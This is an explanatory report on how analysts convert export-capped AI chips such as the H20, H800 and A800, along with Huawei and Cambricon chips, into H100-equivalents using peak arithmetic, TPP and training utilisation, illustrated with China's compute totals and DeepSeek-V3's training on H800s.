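# Converting H20, H800 and other export-capped AI chips into H100-equivalents

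## The capped chips and why analysts need a common unit

An H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit for adding up different kinds of AI chips. The H100 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022, and the size of a mixed stock in H100e is the number of H100s that would do the same work. Analysts most often use the unit to estimate how much computing power China holds. China's stock is unusually mixed and includes the A800, H800 and H20, capped chips that Nvidia made by weakening its standard products until they fell under US export limits.

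Analysts could simply count chips if they were all H100s, but comparing a mix of chips requires a common unit. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025), an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, follows the usual procedure of multiplying the performance of each type of chip by the number of chips, then adding up the results. The total depends on which measure of performance is used, because a chip has several and an export cap may lower one while leaving the rest alone. A thousand H20s match about 150 H100s in peak arithmetic and about 1,200 in memory bandwidth. Both numbers are correct, and choosing one means making an assumption about what the chips are for.

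### What the specifications measure

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and running it is mostly multiplication and addition. Chip makers therefore advertise peak throughput, the most operations per second a chip can perform in theory. The usual unit is the teraflop per second, which is a trillion operations per second on numbers with a fractional part. Delivered throughput, the useful work per second on a real job, is lower.

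Every peak speed figure applies to a specific precision, which is the number of bits (binary digits) the chip uses for each number. Fewer bits mean faster arithmetic but usually more calculation errors, according to the think tank IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). An H100's peak speed doubles when it goes from 16 bits to 8, so comparing one chip's 8-bit speed with another's 16-bit speed can easily produce an error of a factor of two.

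A chip has to fetch the weights from the memory stacked beside the processor before it can multiply them. The size of that memory limits how large a model fits on the chip, and its bandwidth, the number of bytes the chip can read per second, limits how quickly the weights arrive. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so developers split them over several, which then have to exchange partial results continually. Nvidia's fast connection for this is NVLink, which typically joins the eight chips of one server. Slower network cables join the servers to each other.

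Training and inference put different loads on these parts. Training adjusts a model's weights using a large body of data. Inference runs the finished model, and for a language model it has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, so it uses each weight it fetches for many tokens (words or pieces of words). In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time and has to read the weights again for each one, which means a lot of reading for little arithmetic. IFP's rule of thumb is that training is usually limited by arithmetic and inference by memory bandwidth. Prefill is an exception, because it is part of inference but behaves much more like training.

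### The export thresholds

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule issued that October by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, set the first of the limits that shaped the capped chips. A chip needed a licence for China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions, and if its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, was also 4,800 or more. The rule gives 300 teraflops at 16 bits as an example of a speed that reaches 4,800.

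Nvidia's A100, its leading chip of 2020, was just above the arithmetic limit and exactly at the link-speed limit. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992 (312 × 16), and its NVLink runs at 600 gigabytes per second. The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by reducing link speed alone. The A800 is an A100 with NVLink reduced to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 is an H100 with NVLink reduced to the same speed. The rule didn't cover the H800, even though its arithmetic score was more than three times the limit.

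The bureau closed that route a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published in October 2023, removed link speed from the test and introduced a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because datasheets count each such step as two operations, so in practice TPP is the datasheet speed multiplied by the bit length. Where a chip supports several precisions, the highest result counts. A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres, which catches small chips that a buyer could combine in bulk. A data-centre chip falls under the controls if any of these holds:

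- its TPP is 4,800 or more;
- its TPP is 2,400 or more and its density is 1.6 or more;
- its TPP is 1,600 or more and its density is 3.2 or more.

The A800 (4,992) and the H800 (about 15,800) both fail the first test. TrendForce (2025) reported that Nvidia later listed them among the chips the controls cover.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which was almost certainly designed to fit just under the limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, giving it a TPP of 2,368, 32 points under the 2,400 line. Its silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, giving it a density of 2.9, under the 3.2 line. In *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) described the new China chips as straddling both limits perfectly and reported that one of them ran language-model inference over 20% faster than the H100. Neither measure in the 2023 rule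 accounts for memory bandwidth.

In April 2025 Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a stock-market filing that the US government now required a licence to send China the H20, or any other chip achieving the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". This description defines the limit by reference to the H20 and gives no number. The government said it was worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. According to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, one group had alleged that Tencent, a Chinese internet company, was already using H20s in a facility for training a large model.

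The latest threshold comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, which covers the H200 (an H100 with larger and faster memory) and chips of similar or lower power. A chip with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second still needs a licence for China, but officials now judge the application case by case instead of presuming a refusal. Among other conditions, a US laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received.

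### Where sales stood in late 2026

Nvidia (2025) reported that it sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025 and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments that the licence requirement had stranded. In July the Trump administration signalled that it might allow sales after all, Fortune (2025) reported in August. IFP reported in December 2025 that Chinese regulators had banned imports of the H20, apparently to favour domestic chips, but McGuire thinks the refusal was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get something better. Fortune (2025) reported in November that Nvidia's sales of data-centre chips to China had fallen to essentially nothing.

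The administration announced in December 2025 that it would permit sales of a better chip, the H200, and the January rule followed. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries reached China only in August 2026, and that most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that Kress gave no reason, and that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. The Hopper generation includes the H100, H800, H20 and H200, so the halt also covers the H20. Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, leaving about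 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. A count of the computing power installed on the mainland should exclude them.

Renting chips abroad has also become harder. US rules of 16 November bar advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Chinese companies still have the capped chips they installed earlier, so analysts still have to convert them into H100-equivalents.

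### The six chips side by side

The figures below are for the server-module version of each chip, and the A100 is the 80-gigabyte model. Computing speeds are dense peaks in trillions of operations per second, and NVLink speeds are totals for both directions.

| Chip | 8-bit peak | 16-bit peak | Memory | Memory bandwidth | NVLink | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 (integers) | 312 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s | 400 W |
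| A800 | 624 (integers) | 312 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 400 GB/s | 400 W |
| H100 | 1,979 | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 700 W |
| H800 | 1,979 | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s | 700 W |
| H20 | 296 | 148 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 400 W |
| H200 | 1,979 | 989 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 700 W |

The arithmetic and memory figures for the H100 match those in SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, and those for the H200 match Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. The other rows use commonly cited figures. The export rules provide a partial check on these, because the A800 was designed to keep its link speed below 600 gigabytes per second and the H20 to keep its TPP below 2,400.

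Sources often give conflicting numbers for the same chip, usually for mundane reasons. The H100's 16-bit speed, for example, appears as either 989 or 1,979 teraflops. The lower figure is the "dense" speed, which assumes the chip performs every multiplication. The higher is the advertised "sparse" speed, which assumes the chip can skip some zeros in suitably arranged data. The export rules count dense speeds. NVLink speeds also differ by a factor of two, depending on whether a source counts the flow in one direction or both. SemiAnalysis lists the one-direction figure for the H100, 450 gigabytes per second.

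Other discrepancies are errors, and TPP can help find them. Introl, an infrastructure vendor, gives the H200 a TPP of 15,832 on one page, while its *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* gives about 18,500. Multiplying the chip's published dense speed of 1,979 by 8 yields 15,832, but no published dense speed yields 18,500.

The problem is worst for the H20. TweakTown's *NVIDIA Blackwell B30A being prepped for China* puts its performance 28% below the H100's. If that figure described AI arithmetic throughput, the H20 would have a TPP of about 11,400, more than twice the level at which the 2023 rule controls a chip regardless of its performance density. Better estimates are close to the table's figure. The analyst Richard Windsor, cited by Mobile World Live, put the H20 at 14% of the throughput of Nvidia's high-end chip, compared with 15% in the table. McGuire puts the H200's processing power at over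 six times the H20's, and the table implies 6.7 times.

The H20 has NVLink, though some accounts deny it. The same TweakTown article quotes Reuters as saying the chip has it, and the April 2025 licence requirement, which names interconnect bandwidth, would make little sense otherwise.

The table shows two kinds of capped chip. The H800 has the H100's full arithmetic speed and memory but 56% less NVLink speed. A single H800 is therefore as fast as an H100 at AI work, and the cap slows it only when chips have to exchange data, by an amount that depends on how well the software manages the exchange. The H20 has 85% less arithmetic speed than the H100, and no arrangement of chips restores the lost speed. It keeps the full 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink and has 20% more memory than the H100, with about 19% more memory bandwidth.

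## Equivalence by peak arithmetic

The usual way to convert a chip into H100-equivalents is to compare its peak arithmetic speed with the H100's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research group that tracks the growth of AI, uses the standard version of the method:

conversion factor = the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit operations per second

Multiplying the factor by the number of chips gives the stock in H100e. The speeds are dense ones, and the operations can be on integers (INT8) or on floating-point numbers (FP8), which cover a much wider range of sizes. With speeds in trillions of operations per second, the capped chips come out as follows:

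- H20: 296 ÷ 1,979 = 0.15
- A800: 624 ÷ 1,979 = 0.32
- H800: 1,979 ÷ 1,979 = 1.00

One H100e therefore equals 6.7 H20s or 3.2 A800s. The H800 counts as one H100 because its cap lowered only the link speed, which isn't part of the calculation. For the same reason, an A800 counts as much as an A100.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, applies these factors to estimated purchases by Chinese customers. It converts 1,495,352 H20s to 223,658 H100e and counts 116,423 H800s one for one. The H20s outnumber the H800s by nearly thirteen to one but add less than twice as much computing power on this measure. Epoch AI, which supplied the data, often leaves its estimates unrounded because that makes the sums slightly more accurate, but it warns readers not to treat them as precise.

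### Why analysts use it

Epoch AI chose the H100 as the reference because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It chose 8-bit speeds because, as it understands the industry, developers now widely use 8-bit formats for inference and the major labs use them for training. Epoch AI acknowledges that the result is an imperfect proxy taken from on-paper specifications, but argues that operations per second is the most useful single number because AI chips exist to perform operations.

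Using peak speeds is also practical, because chip makers publish them or let them leak, so an analyst can convert a chip without owning one or finding someone who has benchmarked it. This matters most for Chinese chips. ChinaTalk calls the quality of Huawei's chips and software an open question, and expects no answer until outsiders can test them. A benchmark result would also depend on the model, the software version and the tester's skill, whereas anyone can check the ratio of two peak speeds.

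Peak speeds are also easy to add up, which helps analysts reach similar totals. xAI's Colossus data centre held 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s in June 2025, according to IFP. The H100 and H200 have equal arithmetic speeds, so together they count as 200,000 H100e. The GB200 belongs to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after Hopper, and performs 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about 2.5 times as many as the H100. The GB200s therefore add about 76,000 H100e, for a total of roughly 276,000. McGuire puts the same data centre at about 275,000 H200s, or 275,000 H100e.

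### TPP as a cross-check

Total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure, usually gives the same factors. The H20's TPP is 2,368 and the H100's is 15,824 (989 × 16), so the ratio is again 0.15. The two methods agree because, on most chips, halving the number of bits doubles the speed, so speed times bit length is the same at every precision. They give different factors when a chip breaks that pattern.

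| Chip | Peak speed used | 8-bit factor | TPP | TPP factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 (16-bit) | 0.06 | 2,000 | 0.13 |
| A800 | 624 | 0.32 | 4,992 | 0.32 |
| H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| H800 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 15,832 | 1.00 |
| GB200 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 40,000 | 2.5 |
| GB300 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 60,000 | 3.8 |

The V100, an old Nvidia chip, is fastest for AI work at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI uses a chip's highest speed at 8 bits or more, so it would divide the V100's 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed. TPP multiplies speed by bit length, which doubles the V100's H100-equivalent value. The two methods also differ on the GB300, an upgraded Blackwell chip. Its 4-bit speed is 15,000 trillion operations per second, three times its 8-bit speed instead of the usual twice. TPP uses whichever precision gives the highest result, so the GB300's TPP is 1.5 times what its 8-bit speed would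 give.

TPP can also help identify a wrong conversion factor. A chip under the export rules' TPP limit of 4,800 performs fewer than 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it counts for at most 0.30 H100e. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, converts 32,500 units of AMD's MI308X into 21,523 H100e, or 0.66 each. That implies a TPP of about 10,500, but AMD designed the chip to meet the export limits, so the factor is probably at least double what it should be. The error hardly affects ChinaTalk's total because AMD sold so few of these chips, but the same error for the H20 would have been serious.

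### Chips with unclear 8-bit speeds

Nvidia's datasheets state a speed for each precision. Chinese chip makers often don't, and analysts have to fill the gaps.

Huawei's main AI chips in recent years have been the Ascend 910B and 910C. Published 16-bit speeds for the 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, depending on the version, and its 8-bit integer speeds are twice as high. Epoch AI uses the whole range, which puts the 910B between 0.28 and 0.40 H100e. For the 910C, sources give a 16-bit speed of 780 or 800 trillion but no 8-bit speed. Epoch AI assumes the 8-bit speed is again about double, between 1,500 and 1,600 trillion, which makes each 910C equal to 0.76 to 0.81 H100e.

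The assumption that the 910C is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 is reasonable, given how the 910B behaves. If it were no faster at 8 bits, it would count as only 0.40 H100e. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 650,000 of these chips, so the assumption adds roughly 240,000 H100e to China's total, slightly more than all 1.5 million of its H20s contribute.

The 910C's 8-bit mode is for integers, which further complicates the comparison. McGuire notes that Huawei's best chips in late 2025 lacked native FP8 support. IFP still calls the comparison with Hopper fairly straightforward, since 8 bits is the lowest precision on both sides. That is reasonable for inference, where developers can often convert a finished model to integers, but less so for training, because 8-bit training normally uses floating-point numbers. A lab that trains in FP8 on H800s would have to use 16 bits on the 910C,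 which would then count for 0.40 instead of about 0.8.

The A800 has the same limitation. Its 624 trillion operations are on integers, and its fastest floating-point mode for AI is 16-bit, at 312 trillion. Against an H100 that also trains in 16 bits, the A800's factor is 312 ÷ 989, or 0.32 as before. Against an H100 training in FP8, it is 312 ÷ 1,979, or 0.16. IFP reported in December 2025 that developers still trained most models in 16-bit formats, although it considered FP8 the leading format for training at the frontier. The H20 supports FP8, so its factor is 0.15 in either case. An A800 is therefore worth about two H20s when the comparison is with 16-bit training on the H100, and about one when it is with FP8 training.

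Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, presents a messier case. Reports on its Siyuan 590 disagree, and each one leads to a different factor:

- an 8-bit speed of 512 trillion operations gives 0.26;
- a description of the chip as having 80% of an A100's performance gives 0.25;
- a TPP of 4,493, from the investment research firm Bernstein, gives 0.28;
- a 16-bit speed of 345 trillion operations, apparently from a co-founder's slide, gives 0.35.

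Epoch AI uses a factor of 0.26 for the Cambricon 590 and says that the evidence is uncertain. The highest and lowest factors differ by about 40%, but Cambricon has sold so few 590s that the difference barely changes a national total.

### Chips with 4-bit modes

Newer chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, and dividing their 4-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed overstates their H100-equivalence. Huawei showed a system of 1,024 Ascend 950 chips in Shanghai in July 2026. *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (Yang, 2026) reports that it delivers 1 exaflop per second (a million trillion operations) in FP8 and 2 exaflops in FP4, the 4-bit format. Dividing the FP8 figure by the H100's 8-bit speed gives about 505 H100e, or 0.49 per chip. Dividing the FP4 figure by the same speed gives about 1,010 H100e, or 0.99 per chip.

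The lower number is the right one under the standard method, and it is consistent with TPP. But the standard method can mislead here, because it ranks the 950, at 0.49, well below the older 910C, at about 0.8. McGuire treats the 950's lower TPP as a regression and a possible sign that Huawei is struggling to make advanced chips in China. For FP8 training, however, the 950 ranks higher, because it has an FP8 mode while the 910C must use 16 bits, which lowers its value to 0.40. Chinese developers had been preparing for this change. Henan government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) quotes the AI company DeepSeek as saying that an FP8 format called UE8M0 is tailored to the next generation of domestic chips. Huawei may still have had manufacturing trouble, but a drop in TPP is weak evidence for it when the chip gained a useful mode at the same time.

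A chip's 4-bit speed should count only if developers can use it, and IFP argued in December 2025 that it mostly shouldn't count yet. Industry experts told IFP that no developer was using 4-bit arithmetic to speed up the training of large models. OpenAI had trained its GPT-OSS model partly in FP4, but some of the calculation used more bits, so the chips had to run at their 8-bit speed. Nvidia had reported good results from 4-bit training, but on a model with 12 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

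IFP thinks that 4-bit arithmetic adds little to decode either. Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the data read from memory, but a Hopper chip can do that too. It then does the arithmetic in 8 bits and loses little, because its arithmetic units were partly idle anyway. Prefill is the stage most likely to benefit, since arithmetic limits its speed. IFP expected some developers to start using 4-bit arithmetic in 2026, and if they succeed, an estimate that ignores it will become less accurate.

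### The official Chinese total

Precision can also change the meaning of a whole country's total. By the end of 2025, according to the Chinese government, the country had 1,590,000 petaflops per second of "intelligent computing" capacity, its term for computing power suited to AI. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations. If the government means 16-bit operations, the conversion is:

1,590,000,000 trillion ÷ 989 trillion = 1.6 million H100e

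If it means 8-bit operations, the divisor is 1,979 trillion and the answer is 0.8 million.

A reader of ChinaTalk's estimate mentioned the figure in a comment and linked to a speech on the website of the National Data Administration, which runs China's data policy. The speech is probably one that the agency's head, Liu Liehong, gave at the China Development Forum on 23 March 2026, which Trivium China's *Liu Liehong talks up China’s AI surge* (2026) covered. Later reports often repeated the number without giving its numerical precision, including *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%* (Liu, 2026) and Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026).

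Gao (2026) reports in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* that the full text of the agency's annual report, published on 8 June 2026, labels the 1.59 million petaflops "FP16". The right conversion is therefore 1.6 million H100e. Dividing by the H100's 8-bit speed would halve the estimate of China's stock. Some doubt remains about the total, because it is unclear from the label whether the underlying speeds are dense or sparse. If the total includes sparse speeds, the H100e count is too high.

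More recent official figures need the same care. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported 1.88 million petaflops in FP16 at the end of March 2026, or 1.9 million H100e. For the end of June, a news report on the website of China's National Bureau of Statistics gives 2,185 exaflops in FP16, or 2.2 million H100e, but Xinhua's English report, *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026), omits the precision. The head of another official body, the National Institute of Data Development, put the total for the same date at 2.4 million petaflops (Internet Info Agency, 2026), which would be 2.4 million H100e if it is also in FP16. These two totals differ by about 10%, but a missing precision label can change the result by a factor of two.

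### Counting in B300s

Some analysts have begun to use a newer reference chip, Nvidia's B300, the flagship of the Blackwell generation. IFP uses B300s running at 8 bits to measure the computing power that the United States and China would each gain in 2026. The likely reason is that readers want a unit they recognise, which is also why Epoch AI chose the H100. IFP estimates that Blackwells would make up about 65% of the combined computing power of Hoppers and Blackwells by the end of 2025.

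To convert H100e to B300-equivalents, divide by the B300's value in H100e, which depends on the version. In an eight-chip server, the B300 performs 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second and is worth 2.3 H100e. In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, where it is called the GB300, it performs 5,000 trillion and is worth 2.5 H100e. An H800 is therefore 0.44 or 0.40 B300-equivalents, and an H20 is 0.066 or 0.059. A million H20s, which are 150,000 H100e, are 66,000 or 59,000 B300-equivalents.

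Changing the unit doesn't alter any comparison between chips or countries, though the smaller numbers may leave a different impression. An H800 is still worth 6.7 H20s. The B300's 4-bit mode, which the H100 lacks, can alter the comparison. Using the B300's 4-bit speed as the reference cuts every Hopper chip to a third of its value, so an H800 falls from 0.44 to 0.15.

IFP handles this by keeping the B300's 8-bit speed as the unit and counting a B300 as three units wherever developers can fully use 4-bit arithmetic. American companies own most of the Blackwells, so this choice greatly affects the comparison with China. IFP estimates that if the United States exported no AI chips to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any, the United States would gain 21 times as much new computing power as China at 8 bits and 49 times as much with 4-bit arithmetic. IFP's earlier estimate for that scenario, based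 on TPP, was 31 times. The number of chips is about the same in all three estimates, which differ mainly in how much credit 4-bit operations get.

### "Six times" and "twelve times" the H20

People in the American debate over chip exports often say that the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, and that the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell that Nvidia proposed for China, is more than twelve times as powerful as the H20.

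McGuire's "over six times" for the H200 fits the specifications, which put it at 6.7 times the H20 on either 8-bit speed or TPP. IFP's "almost 6x" may describe the increase over the H20 (5.7 times) rather than the ratio.

The B30A comparison comes from IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, which treats the chip as half a B300. In *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China*, the writer Zvi quotes IFP's Saif Khan as applying the multiplier to "processing performance", which almost certainly means TPP. IFP's report also used TPP to estimate the American lead over China, and half of the GB300's TPP is 30,000, or 12.7 times the H20's 2,368, which is consistent with the multiplier. The same arithmetic explains IFP's estimate that a Blackwell weakened by 30% to 50% would have roughly 12 to 17 times the H20's computing power.

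The twelvefold figure is based on TPP, so it includes the Blackwell's extra-fast 4-bit mode. The table below gives each chip's multiple of the H20 calculated in other ways.

| Measure | H200 ÷ H20 | B30A ÷ H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| TPP | 6.7 | 12.7 |
| Fastest speed at any precision | 6.7 | 25 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.2 | 1.0 |

A B30A is worth 1.9 H200s on TPP, but only about 1.3 in the 8-bit arithmetic that frontier labs were using when IFP wrote. Readers who compare "six times" with "twelve times" will conclude that it is worth two, which is nearly right only on TPP. The twelvefold figure is correct for TPP, but it suits an argument about legal thresholds better than one about what a Chinese lab could do with the chip in its first year.

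The last row of the table matters more for text generation. McGuire puts the H200's memory bandwidth 20% above the B30A's, so the B30A reads memory at 4 terabytes per second, as fast as the H20. The B30A, though "twelve times as powerful," would therefore be little or no faster than the H20 on work limited by memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk considers H100e better suited to measuring training performance and says the H20 is arguably more powerful than the H100 for inference, but it uses peak arithmetic for lack of a better method.

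### The case for using it for training

Peak arithmetic has its strongest justification in training. A training run needs a roughly fixed number of operations, which the size of the model and the amount of data determine. The time it takes is:

training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. If two chips have the same utilisation, only their peak speeds matter for the comparison. A run that takes ten days on 10,000 H100s would then take 67 days on 10,000 H20s.

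The formula also supports adding up different chips. As IFP argues, a single chip's power has limited strategic importance when a buyer can connect more chips, and operations from a thousand weak chips are as useful as those from a few hundred strong ones, provided the network is fast enough.

The weak point of this method is that it assumes equal utilisation, and datasheets don't list utilisation. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, although it has about 80% of the H100's TPP. If so, the 910C's utilisation is only three quarters of the H100's, and a conversion based on specifications overstates its performance by a third. The H800's factor of 1.00 depends on the same assumption. It holds for training only if developers can keep the chip's arithmetic units as busy as an H100's despite data links less than half as fast.

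## Equivalence for training

For training, the ideal conversion factor is a ratio of delivered speeds: how fast a chip trains a given model, divided by how fast an H100 trains the same model. Peak arithmetic supplies part of that ratio and utilisation supplies the rest:

training factor = peak factor × (the chip's utilisation ÷ the H100's utilisation)

Peak arithmetic speed gives a fair first estimate of a chip's H100-equivalence in training because training, like prefill, processes many tokens at once and spends little time waiting for memory. A GB200's peak speed is 2.5 times an H100's. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports tests of Nvidia's training software on both chips. When training Alibaba's Qwen3-235B in 16-bit arithmetic on 256 chips of each type, a GB200 processed 2.4 times as many tokens per second as an H100. For DeepSeek-V3 in 8-bit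 arithmetic the ratio was 2.8, though that test used 1,024 H100s and only 256 GB200s, which probably favoured the GB200. The estimate from peak speed was about 6% too high for Qwen3-235B and 11% too low for DeepSeek-V3.

The capped chips are a harder test, because the caps weakened some parts of each chip and left others alone.

### Model FLOP utilisation

The usual measure of utilisation in training is model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the share of peak speed that goes into arithmetic the model needs:

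MFU = tokens per second per chip × operations per token ÷ peak operations per second

A common shortcut is to estimate the operations per token as six times the number of active parameters, the weights that the model uses for each token. For each weight, two of the six operations are the multiplication and addition that produce the model's prediction, and the other four are used to calculate how to adjust the weight. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives the fuller formula from Google's 2022 PaLM paper, which adds a term for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others. MFU excludes arithmetic that a chip repeats to save memory. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that MFU also differs from the "GPU utilisation" that monitoring tools display, which can stay high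 while a chip is mostly waiting for data.

No real training run gets close to 100% MFU. Even on large, isolated matrix multiplications, an H100 reaches only 70–75% of its 16-bit peak, according to SemiAnalysis tests cited in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Training runs do worse, by widely varying amounts. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% for a small model on 128 H100s. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) gives 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 on much larger H100 clusters, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for a run on B300s. Because MFU varies this much, comparing two chips' MFUs is only useful when the model, the number of chips and the software are similar.

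Much of the spread comes from how developers divide a model among chips. They usually combine several methods:

- Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own share of the data. The groups combine their results after every step.
- Tensor parallelism splits individual multiplications between chips. It needs so much communication that developers normally keep it inside one server, on NVLink.
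- Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few of the model's layers. Some chips sit idle at the start and end of a step, and engineers call these gaps bubbles.
- Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks ("experts") and use only a few for each token. Each chip holds some of the experts, and the tokens travel to them.

All four make chips wait for each other, and they tend to wait longer in larger clusters. *MegaScale* (2024) reports that, in training on A100-generation Nvidia chips, MFU fell from 59.1% to 55.2% as the cluster grew to 12,288 chips.

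Failures also slow training, because one broken chip usually stops the whole run and the others then have to repeat any work done since the model was last saved. The 21% in the *Beam Model Technical Report* is for steady running. Counting the slow warm-up after restarts lowers it to 18%, a loss of one seventh of the speed on the same chips.

Software can matter more than any of this. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) reports that a training system built by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, trained the same model 1.65 to 1.88 times as fast as Nvidia's open-source Megatron-LM on the same H800s.

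The H800 and H20 need no software discount because they run CUDA, the platform Nvidia has refined for more than fifteen years. Huawei's chips do need one because they run CANN, Huawei's equivalent, which Blablová and Rahman describe as bug-prone and poorly documented. The size of that discount is unclear. Blablová and Rahman take DeepSeek's 60% figure for the Ascend 910C as a share of the H100's theoretical peak, which would put the 910C at about 80% of its own peak, a higher share than the H100 achieves. If the 60% is a share of the H100's actual performance, the 910C reaches about 58% of its own peak, which seems more likely.

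### DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s

The best-documented training run on capped chips is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training (the main stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text) covered 14.8 trillion tokens on 2,048 H800s and took 2.664 million GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. The MFU follows from these numbers:

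- operations needed: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.29 × 10²⁴
- chip-seconds used: 2.664 million × 3,600 = 9.59 × 10⁹
- delivered speed per chip: 343 trillion operations per second
- MFU against the 16-bit peak: 343 ÷ 989 = 35%
- MFU against the 8-bit peak: 343 ÷ 1,979 = 17%

Neither the FP8 peak nor the 16-bit peak is quite right, because DeepSeek did most of the multiplications in FP8 but kept attention and a few other sensitive parts at higher precision. Most published MFUs use the 16-bit peak, so 35% is the figure to compare with them, though DeepSeek's run could also use the chip's faster FP8 mode.

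*Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), reports a measured speed of 385 trillion operations per second, or 38.9% of the 16-bit peak. This is higher than the shortcut's 35% because the engineers include attention, and so count 250 billion operations per token instead of 222 billion. Both percentages reflect the same throughput of about 1,540 tokens per second on each H800. The paper also gives a figure of 43.7%, which includes the half of the attention calculation that the model doesn't need. The same run therefore has an MFU of 17%, 35%, 39% or 44%, depending on the convention, so tokens per second are safer for comparing chips on one model.

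The total of 2.664 million GPU-hours also appears to be calculated from the steady training speed rather than taken from a log of time used. The technical report gives a rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which comes to exactly 2.664 million for 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek reports no rollbacks during training, but ordinary hardware faults would have added some time that this total seems to omit.

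### How DeepSeek worked around the slower links

The H800's NVLink carries 200 gigabytes per second in each direction, and DeepSeek got about 160 in practice. The network between servers offered each chip 50. V3 puts heavy demands on both, because each token goes to eight of 256 experts, which DeepSeek had spread over 64 chips in eight servers. Left alone, the chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating. DeepSeek dealt with this in several ways:

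- Its engineers wrote a schedule called DualPipe, which feeds data into the pipeline from both ends and pairs the calculations for one batch with the data transfers for another. The transfers then take place while the chip is busy anyway.
- They restricted each token to experts in at most four servers. A token crosses the slow network once per server, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips inside.
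- They sent tokens to the experts in FP8, halving the traffic in that direction.
- They avoided tensor parallelism in training, since it depends on NVLink more than the other methods do. This took a lot of work on saving memory.

The schedule overlapped nearly all of the communication with computation. Zhao and colleagues measured a training step at 19.9 seconds, of which pipeline bubbles took 2.1. But the workarounds used up to 20 of the H800's 132 processing units for communication instead of the model's arithmetic, and the four-server rule restricted the model's design.

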